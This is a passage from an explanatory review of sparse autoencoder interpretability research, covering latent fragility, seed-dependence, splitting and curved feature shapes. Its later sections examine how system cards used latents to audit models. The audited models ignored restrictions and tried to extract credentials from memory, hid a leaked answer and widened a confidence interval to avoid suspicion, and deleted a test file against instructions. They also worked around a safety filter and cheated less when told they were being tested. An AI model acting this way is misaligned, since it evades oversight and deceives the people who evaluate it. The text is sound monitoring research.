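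Chanin also reran the tests on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. On one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between trained and frozen SAEs was smaller, at 0.03, although averaging over several training runs makes smaller gaps detectable.

### One concept per latent

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that explaining a model's behaviour in terms of latents requires a set of "atomic interpretable units", in which latents and concepts match one to one. The dictionary should cover every concept and have no idle latents, and only a few latents should be active at once.

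Zhang and Wang's main new measure accounts for how much each latent is used. They sort latents into four groups by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation in the code, and sample from each group. For every sampled latent, a language model uses a description of the latent to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fires on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

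Across more than 600 SAEs, the order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was largest for Batch TopK, at 5.9 percentage points, and absent for JumpReLU and gated SAEs. In a separate test on 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, with no language model as judge, dominant latents were also less likely to fire only within a single concept.

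Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang defined as latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs split one direction between different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. Descriptions based only on where the two latents fire would make them look like separate features, despite their similar effects on the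 model.

This example is stronger evidence about the model than the ranking scores are, because it includes an intervention. Zhang and Wang say that dominant latents contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's code. A low ranking score is also ambiguous, because the latent may mix several concepts or may track a single property that is hard to put into words. A model could well use units that fail a test designed around human concepts.

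### What synthetic data take for granted

Readable labels and high benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered a model's features. But its latents need not be arbitrary. TopK found about 3,197 of 3,200 directions it had not been given, which would be practically impossible by chance. When activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, at least one common design can find those directions, and other designs fail because they estimate them poorly.

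Synthetic data can't show whether a language model's activations have this structure, because researchers build the structure into the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, not in the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. Their results show that SAEs can fail even if the hypothesis is true, but they don't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. SAEs trained on real models could fail both because their design or training is flawed and because the hypothesis is false.

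The best reason to take synthetic results seriously is that they reproduce patterns seen on real models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs have better latents than their reconstruction would suggest, matching pursuit SAEs have worse ones, and supervised probes beat SAEs. This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations, but other kinds of data might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this by building synthetic data on rival assumptions, such as features that form curved surfaces instead of single directions, and seeing which version makes SAEs behave most as they do on language models.

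## Three explanations: arbitrary choice, poor estimation, or no unique units

Taken one at a time, none of the five findings proves that latents fail to match the model's own units. A critic of SAEs can reply that the findings are much stronger together. The combined argument goes like this:

1. An SAE's latents are fragile, change with the random seed, split, absorb one another's cases and leave part of the activation unexplained.
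2. The model's own units would do none of these things.
3. Therefore an SAE's latents are not the model's own units.

Premise 1 is true of dictionaries but not of every latent in them. About half the latents in a GPT-2 SAE reappeared in nearly all of 95 other runs, and synonym swaps didn't switch off any of the strongest latents in the study of adversarial edits. So even if premise 2 were right, the argument would only show that a dictionary as a whole isn't the list of the model's units, and thousands of its latents could still be units.

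Premise 2 is the bigger problem because it confuses a model's units with an SAE's estimate of them. Retraining the SAE with a different seed or dictionary size can't change the units, but it can change a poor estimate of them. Splitting can also be an estimation error, since a larger dictionary can replace correct latents for colours and shapes with combinations such as "blue square". An incomplete list of correct units would also leave reconstruction error, and fragility can occur even when the estimate is good.

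### Fragile units and stable arbitrary coordinates

A canonical unit can be as fragile as any latent. Suppose a model measures its activation along one direction and closes a bracket only if the result is above 5, and later layers use nothing else from the activation. The model then has one unit, "the measurement is above 5", and this one-item list is unique, complete and atomic by construction. If an activation of length 50 measures 5.01, a push of 0.02 in the opposite direction, or 0.04% of the activation's length, turns the unit off.

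The reverse is also possible. Take a random rotation R of the activation space and describe each activation h by its rotated coordinates Rh. For any two activations,

‖Rh − Rh′‖ = ‖h − h′‖

so an edit that moves the activation by 1% of its length moves the rotated coordinates by exactly the same amount. These coordinates are very stable, but they are also arbitrary, since there are infinitely many rotations and nothing about the model favours one. If someone kept only the 40 largest coordinates, as a TopK SAE does with its scores, the list of survivors could change after a tiny edit. The instability would come from the cutoff, because the coordinates are the same as before.

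Cutoffs cause a lot of switching in real SAEs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one latent at one layer of a small Pythia model and recorded the effect on the SAE at the next layer. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed which latents the second SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. Weakening a latent by a tenth changed the selection in 19–25% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the code. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent can fade in gradually from zero, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5%.

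Li also found evidence that this switching exaggerates the change in the model. A prediction that included the switches matched the second SAE's code much better than one that ignored them, with a median error of 0.12 instead of 0.74. But when Li wrote the two predicted codes back into the model, the one with the switches was worse at predicting the effect on subject–verb agreement. The latents that entered and left added up to a larger change than the model had made. The test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it suggests that some latent fragility is an artefact of hard selection. This artefact would affect a correct latent near the cutoff as much as a wrong one.

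The combined argument therefore fails as a proof, but it might still work as an inference to the best explanation, depending on what else could produce the same findings.

### Several dictionaries that fit equally well

One possibility is that many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, and the seed, the penalty and the dictionary size determine which one training produces. This is true of the evenly filled plane, where every choice of axes gives the same loss. The explanation has good support for dictionary size, since no size has stood out as the right one.

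Arbitrary choice is a less convincing explanation for disagreement between seeds. If different seeds led to dictionaries that really tied, longer training should do little to bring the runs together. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of the latents it classified were stable across seeds after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. Much of the early disagreement therefore seems to come from unfinished training. The disagreement that persists after long training fits a true tie best, such as the 8% or so of one-off latents that remained in GPT-2 after 10 billion tokens.

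The seed also affects some latents more than others, in a predictable way. Six measurements from a single run, including how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, predicted whether the latent would reappear under another seed. They scored 0.259 higher than firing frequency alone, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A classifier fitted on one run worked almost as well on others. So "arbitrary" may describe some parts of a dictionary, but it is misleading when applied to the whole.

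### Real units, badly estimated

The model may also have a definite list of units that SAEs are bad at finding. In one test on synthetic data with known features, TopK recovered nearly all of them while three other SAE designs recovered almost none, so an SAE can fail even when such a list exists.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence that estimation matters on real activations too. Its method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, an iterative solver finds a sparse code using the current dictionary, and a second step corrects the strengths that the sparsity penalty has shrunk. Training then updates the dictionary. A further penalty applies when latents that fire together point in similar directions.

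A test compared ConSDL with TopK on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions, about 60 active features and between 3,072 and 12,288 features in total. When all features were equally common, the average cosine similarity between TopK's latents and the true features fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others.

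This qualifies the earlier evidence that a better encoder helps little. Choi and colleagues confirm that a solver can't make up for a bad dictionary. When they applied one to TopK's worst dictionary, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was still 0.02. But using the solver throughout training produces better codes, which lead to a better dictionary.

On two language models and two vision models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. Six ordinary SAE designs averaged about 0.71 and 0.57 on these measures. Compared with the best ordinary design on each measure, the correlation between strengths was 13% higher, but the similarity between directions was only 2% higher. Agreement was also lower than on synthetic data, and Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations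 may not be sparse sums of single directions.

Better agreement between seeds didn't stop latents from splitting. In a small ConSDL dictionary for a vision model, one latent represented golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times the size, six latents resembled it, representing things like fur, tails and muzzles. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. The six latents may well represent real visual properties, but it is hard to explain the splitting by poor estimation alone.

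Estimation can also fail because an encoder's design can't represent certain units. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions built into each encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK latents compete, which allows more flexible regions, but a fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

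Hindupur and colleagues' experiments confirm both limits on simple data. On clusters of points in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU latents achieved a perfect F1 score in detecting a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but never scored above about 0.5 on one that a line couldn't. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. They also built a design based on distances that did better on both tests, but they don't consider it best for all data. The clusters they used were mutually exclusive, unlike most properties of text.

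Combining latents solves only part of the problem. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a group of ReLU latents that must all fire together can't exactly isolate a concept if other inputs lie inside the smallest convex region containing that concept. For example, if "mammal" surrounds "dog" in activation space, no such group can pick out the mammals that aren't dogs. The theorem concerns what latents could represent under ideal conditions, so trained SAEs may do worse.

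### Units with more than one dimension

Both explanations so far assume that any unit would be a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features are not. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can separate it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds are an example of the second.

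A circle is irreducible because the two coordinates of a point on it, (cos θ, sin θ), are dependent and usually both active, however the axes are rotated. For example, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing SAEs by the similarity of their directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for months and for years of the 20th century. They then used prompts like "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use such circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the layer's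 entire activation.

The plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well in this test as one fitted directly to the weekday prompts. It also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane had no effect. Together, the latents captured something the model uses, even if no single latent was a unit. Gerasimov and colleagues found a looser version of this pattern, in which one-off latents fill a similar region in every run.

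Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the idea to other curved shapes, or manifolds, including those for colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE could capture such a shape with a few latents that span its dimensions and always fire together, or it could tile the shape with latents that each cover a small patch. The five SAE designs they tested did something in between, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents shared each shape, and rebuilding it took far more latents than it has dimensions. In the shape for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

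Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why dictionaries differ between seeds, since several sets of latents can cover a shape equally well. It probably explains less than they suggest. Any direction in a plane lies within 45° of one of four evenly spaced latents, so two runs that each cover the plane this way will have matches with cosines of at least 0.707, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.7. Latents would count as missing only if the shared region had at least three dimensions or the latents pointed partly outside it. The one-off latents in GPT-2 spanned hundreds of dimensions, but nobody has shown that this region consists of curved concepts.

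Two recent studies also complicate the weekday circle. Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February, rather than by moving around the circle. Transferring the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". The reverse transfer made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. A group of 28 neurons does the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

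The circle can still be how the model stores the starting month, which would explain why moving a point on it changes the answer, but it isn't the unit in which the model does the sum. The numbers in the sum are also arranged in circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the result from Feucht and colleagues doesn't support single directions as the units either. It undermines the inference that a shape seen in the activations is a unit of computation.

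Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle from an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. In natural text, the weekday activations formed seven clusters once they removed shifts common to all seven days.

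Weekdays are the best-known example of a multidimensional feature, but if the model has seven discrete weekday states, seven latents, one per day, may describe them quite well. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are themselves discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. It is also unclear how common multidimensional features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and don't know why they didn't find more interpretable ones.

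### A network that draws giraffes

A thought experiment popular among interpretability researchers extends this point to a network that draws any animal on request. The first half of the network identifies the requested animal and represents it as fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The second half draws whatever those numbers describe. The second half doesn't need the concept of a giraffe, and it would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers correctly, even if it had never been trained on one.

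An SAE trained on the second half would probably still find a "giraffe" latent, and a larger SAE might find "fat giraffe". As with "blue square", the sparsity penalty is lower for the combination. If the fifty attributes are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty is 50 with a separate latent for each attribute and √50, or about 7, with a single "giraffe" latent.

This "giraffe" latent would do well on most of the tests so far. It could appear with every random seed, its label would be accurate, and adding its direction to the activation would make the network draw a giraffe. But to understand how the network draws, we would still have to look at the fifty attributes.

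The usual reply is that a language model has thousands of tasks and performs only a few at a time. The animal attributes are inactive while it writes Latin or debugs code, so they are sparse across all text even if they are all active whenever the model describes an animal. The dictionary must also cover every other task, so an SAE may learn fifty attributes rather than a thousand animals. This is a good reason to doubt that SAEs always go wrong in this way, but it makes the outcome depend on the dictionary's size. It also describes a model whose natural units are groups of directions, with few groups active at a time and many directions active within each of them.

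### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change the SAE.

| Finding | Arbitrary choice | Poor estimation | Multidimensional or hierarchical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fragility | No clear prediction, since arbitrary coordinates can be stable | Falls with better codes and dictionaries, except near cutoffs | Latents switch while the position in the subspace barely changes |
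| Seed-dependence | Remains after perfect training, with runs tied on loss | Falls with more training and better solvers | Latents differ between runs, but subspaces come back |
| Feature splitting | Follows the dictionary size, with no natural end | Stops once the dictionary can hold the true list | Continues as more latents cover the same subspace |
| Feature absorption | Changes with the penalty, with no correct answer | Disappears with the right objective | General and specific latents divide up a shared structure |
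| Reconstruction error | About equal for rival dictionaries | Shrinks towards noise | Has a floor for sparse codes of single directions |

Poor estimation best explains seed-dependence, which longer training and better solvers both reduced. It is weakest at explaining splitting, which continued in larger dictionaries and was more pronounced with ConSDL. The error that larger dictionaries seem unable to remove is consistent with multidimensional units, but also with a dense component that no list of units describes. Absorption falls when researchers change the objective, which is expected under both arbitrary choice and poor estimation. The resulting latents would be more correct if the problem is poor estimation and merely different if the choice is arbitrary, and only interventions on the model can determine which is true.

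The explanations can also all be true of different parts of one dictionary. A model might represent Arabic script as a single direction that every run finds, colours as a curved surface that each run divides differently, and rare word fragments so weakly that how the dictionary represents them depends on the seed.

### Why five findings are not five witnesses

Much of the combined argument's strength comes from the number of findings, but they are weaker evidence if they have common causes. Suppose, for illustration, that each finding is three times as likely if latents are not the model's units as if they are. Five independent findings would turn even odds into 243 to 1 against latents being the model's units. If the five came from only two underlying causes, the odds would be 9 to 1. The gap would also be large for ratios close to three.

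The sparsity penalty is one such cause, because Dorrell's results imply that it encourages both absorption and splitting. Engels and colleagues describe another effect of the penalty. An SAE can rebuild a circle with two latents if both can fire at once, but the penalty discourages simultaneous firing, so the SAE is likely to learn many overlapping latents around the circle instead.

Applying the same penalty to the circle produces both splitting and fragility. With twelve evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, neighbouring latents are 30° apart, and the reconstruction error is at most 26% of the activation's length. With 36 latents, each of the original twelve has split into three, and the maximum error falls to 9%. The choice of active latent also becomes more fragile, because a 5° movement around the circle now has a 50% chance of switching it, up from 17%.

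Overlap between directions is another common cause. It can cause encoder errors, and crowding among latents helps predict which will reappear after retraining. In at least one small SAE, near-duplicate pairs seemed too rare to explain much, so the relevant overlap may be among larger groups of latents.

The five findings don't all have the same cause, though. If they did, they should get better or worse together, and they don't. ReLU SAEs have very reproducible latents but explain less variance than TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit SAEs have low reconstruction error but severe absorption. With ConSDL, SAEs trained from different seeds learn similar latents, but broad latents still split.

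Measuring fragility and seed-dependence on the same latents would be the most direct way to find out how far they share a cause, but no published study appears to have done this for edits to the input text. Research on GPT-2 gives an indirect hint. Huang and colleagues found that rarer latents were more likely to stop firing when a text was paraphrased, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-off latents fire less often than recurring ones. The fragile latents and the one-off latents could be largely the same, or rarity could make latents vulnerable in two unrelated ways.

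Li comes closest to a joint test. Li mapped how latents at one layer affect those at the next, then transferred the map from one training run to another. Much of the map was lost when each run kept only its selected latents, and the lost part lay on latents just below the cutoff. So the cutoff that makes latents switch after a small push also makes two runs look more different than they are. But Li changed the strength of latents inside the model, not the text, so we can't tell from this result whether the latents that a one-word edit switches off are also the ones that disappear in a retrained SAE.

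## Reading latents as evidence about a model's cognition

Whichever explanation is right, AI developers already use latents as evidence about what their models are doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests, describes several cases. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used its latents to look for misbehaviour that might not be obvious from the model's text.

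### A guilt latent and a missing tool

Anthropic started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find latents corresponding to each concept. Anthropic also added latents that had stood out in individual transcripts.

It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

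In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this plan, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic says the model represented the restriction it was ignoring as a moral matter, and worries that rewarding such episodes could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

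That is a lot to infer from one latent. Anthropic supports the label with the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and the words its direction makes more likely, but it reports no intervention on this latent. The latent might respond to any action that gets around a restriction, in which case its firing would not imply anything like guilt.

The flagging method also guarantees false alarms. A top-1% cutoff flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent. If Anthropic monitored 50 latents that fired independently, at least one would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. The method therefore relies mainly on later filtering to remove false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they get through.

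### Turning a latent up and down

Another case included an intervention. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe or risky code fired occasionally and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

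Anthropic added this latent's direction to the activations at every token, or subtracted it, and had the model continue from the same transcript. Both changes made the search for credentials less common. If the latent simply promoted risky code, adding its direction should have made the search more common. Instead, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to go on when the direction was added, and it pursued the task by ordinary means when the direction was subtracted.

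Anthropic suggests that the latent carries both the idea of a risky action and a negative association with it, and that the association triggers a refusal when strong enough. In some other settings, a moderate push did increase misbehaviour before a stronger one led to refusals. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent's direction were also all negative and high in arousal. An emotion vector is a direction found by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. But even the top three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent's direction.

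This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic arrived at it after seeing the results, and it could fit many patterns of increases and decreases. Anthropic also doesn't report a comparison with random vectors for this test, although it used one in other experiments. Still, general disruption wouldn't easily explain why the model refused in one condition and used legitimate methods in the other.

### What a silent latent shows

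In a third case, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. A search it wrote for another purpose was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Latents related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired as it did so.

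Those latents add little here, because the model had already reasoned in plain text that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". More interestingly, no concerning latent was active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives less weight to the absence of a latent. The model had deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify tests. Another method suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded. Anthropic found no latent for this, but suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

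These two judgements may be consistent. In the database case, latents for cheating fired moments later, so the SAE clearly had some. But a latent can work in most contexts and still miss some, as the S latent missed "short". Before treating the cheating latents' inactivity as evidence of an accident, one would want to know how often they fire on searches that really are attempts to cheat.

Anthropic says that these analyses used early versions of the model and that it hasn't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. It also didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

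### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about a latent is that it correlates with a concept. Testing this requires labelled examples that were not used to choose the latent's label, including paraphrases and near misses, and counting both misses and false alarms. Latent fragility and absorption are the main threats because both make a latent miss cases. Splitting is also a threat if the latent covers only one variety of the concept. Seed-dependence hardly matters, since a latent that only one training run finds can still detect the concept accurately.

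A stronger claim is that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour. Testing this requires an intervention, a comparison with random directions of the same size, and ideally a prediction made beforehand. A well-controlled effect would remain despite the five findings, but absorption can make it misleading, as with the "short" latent, whose effect on spelling came from the S direction. Negative results are less secure, because switching off one split latent leaves the others active, and the model may also use information about the property in the reconstruction error.

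The strongest claim is that the latent is a unit the model computes with. To support it, researchers would have to show that later layers read this variable itself, rather than its parts or a larger group it belongs to. For a "blue square" latent, that would mean finding effects that can't be reproduced by changing "blue" and "square" separately. Seed-dependence, splitting, absorption and reconstruction error all make this claim harder to defend. Fragility alone is a weaker objection, because a model's own units can also switch after a tiny change.

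"The model knew that it was breaking a rule" falls between the last two claims. It implies that the model had, and could use, the information that a rule applied. It doesn't imply that a single latent was the unit carrying that information, so it could be true even if no SAE latent is canonical. But a latent that fires on text about breaking rules is not enough evidence for it.

### When a latent's label and its effect come apart

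A latent's label may not predict its effect on the model, even when the label is accurate and the effect is large. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this with three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They ran the model on the same prompt with and without one latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The latent's effect in that context, Δ, is the difference in the model's scores for every possible next token.

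They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per latent and measured whether the effects pointed the same way:

consistency = average of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of contexts a and b

A latent that always pushes the scores in the same direction gets a value of 1. A latent gets about 0 if its effects in different contexts are unrelated, but also if it pushes one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested for opposite effects, effects in a few distinct directions, and effects confined to a few dimensions.

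One group of latents came from a method for finding those involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Most of the rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

The latents in the other group were almost always active when the model solved tasks using information in the prompt, such as copying the word that had followed an earlier phrase. Only three of these 239 latents had a consistent direction, but switching off nine of the 239 together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

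These latents could still be units of computation even though their effects are inconsistent. A unit for "copy the word that came next last time" should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and a "Paris" unit might raise the score of "France" after one phrase and "French" after another. The result counts against the narrower idea that a latent always pushes the model towards the same words.

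The figure for the country group may also understate how common consistent effects are, because in one SAE the selection method picked 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of those probably have little to do with countries. The study also covers only one layer of one fairly small model. But together with Anthropic's risky-code latent, it is good evidence that researchers have to measure a latent's effect rather than infer it from the label.

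### A deception latent fires

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found that latents related to bugs and deception had fired, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

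Such a latent has several possible readings, and different checks would separate them.

| Reading | Check | Result that would support the reading |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to a surface cue | Put typical words from texts about deception into honest text, and paraphrase the original without them | It fires on the honest text or stops firing on the paraphrase |
| It is a general latent with absorbed exceptions | Compare it with a linear probe on many kinds of lie | The probe detects some lies that the latent misses, and a narrower latent carries the probe's direction |
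| It is one of several split latents | Find latents with similar directions in this SAE and in others of different sizes, then change them singly and together | Related latents fire on other lies, and changing the group has a larger effect |
| It represents someone else's deception | Rewrite the text so that only the user or a character deceives | It fires just as strongly |
| It represents recognition after the fact | Check when it fires, and switch it off before the misleading words | It fires only afterwards, or switching it off earlier changes nothing |

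Anthropic's investigation mostly concerned the last of these. It used an attribution graph, which traces how latents at earlier layers and tokens contribute to an output. The graph contained two competing mechanisms. One copied the tool's result, and the other retrieved an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it used the tool. The output followed the second, so Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

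Deception latents fired after the model had written the corrected answer. They can't have caused that answer, because a language model produces text in order and later activations can't affect earlier tokens. Anthropic thinks the model recognised afterwards that its report was misleading. Two other tests support this interpretation. A tool that describes activations in words produced a description mentioning a deceptive response, and when the model continued the conversation in the user's role, it wrote a message questioning the answer.

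The evidence that the model recognised an error is stronger than the evidence that it regarded the error as deceptive. Some of the latents that fired were for false information or mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report testing the deception latents on honest mistakes. The absorption and splitting checks mainly concern lies that a latent fails to fire on, so they matter much less here than they would if an auditor wanted to conclude that a model had not been deceptive.

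In another case from the same card, a user asked the model to help disguise safety tests so that another model couldn't recognise them. The request was legitimate research, but the model refused. Latents for deception and harmful requests had already fired on the user's message, so Anthropic took them to reflect how the model had classified the request rather than any intent of its own to deceive.

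### Agreement between methods

Anthropic rarely relies on a single latent alone, which is a natural reply to doubts about any one of them. For Mythos Preview, it also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models to describe activations in words. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The pair explained 60–80% of the activations' variance. Because a verbaliser isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, it might describe things for which an SAE has no latent.

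Verbalisers confabulate. For example, a verbaliser given a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right even when the details were false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they advise looking for recurring themes.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme ending in "grab it", the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to one about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked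 only about half the time.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of transcripts involve deception, and each method flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. A flag from one method raises the probability of deception to about 7.5%. A second flag raises it to 39% if the methods' errors are independent, but adds nothing if their errors are identical.

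SAEs and verbalisers are probably somewhere in between. Both learn to rebuild the same model's activations, and either could respond to deception as a topic when the model isn't deceiving anyone. A verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model that has been trained to summarise text, so it may partly describe what a reader would infer from the passage.

The methods sometimes disagree in informative ways. After a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a workaround, and latents for secrecy and policy violations fired. The verbaliser's output, however, described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who saw only the latents might easily have concluded that the model thought it was doing something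 wrong.

Agreement is more convincing when it is between observation and intervention. Anthropic found that destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, tended to follow higher readings on positive emotion vectors and lower readings on negative ones. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made such actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. The steering results could have contradicted the readings, so their agreement supports a causal role for these directions. It doesn't support a claim about what the model feels, and Anthropic notes that the vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters.

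### Scores for awareness of being tested

Nobody can check directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbaliser's output varied as expected. It mentioned tests more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the verbaliser tracks something related to testing, but a tool that detected artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

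Anthropic also tried an intervention on Mythos Preview, using directions built from contrasting prompts rather than SAE latents. Suppressing directions related to tests and monitoring made an early version of the model cooperate more with misuse, while random vectors had smaller effects. Any effect on deception was small. Some awareness of tests therefore seems to influence behaviour, but the intervention may also have suppressed other things, such as general suspicion of the user.

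Anthropic has since turned such readings into a score. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the internal readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

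The score comes from a judge's assessment of the readings, even though that definition sounds causal. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to say how reassuring a good result in these audits is.

A simple behavioural test can provide some of the missing evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. This was quick, tentative work on one environment, but it shows a large effect without interpreting any latents. It doesn't show how often the model suspects a test when nobody mentions one, so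 internal readings are still useful for that question.

### Realism, usefulness and real patterns

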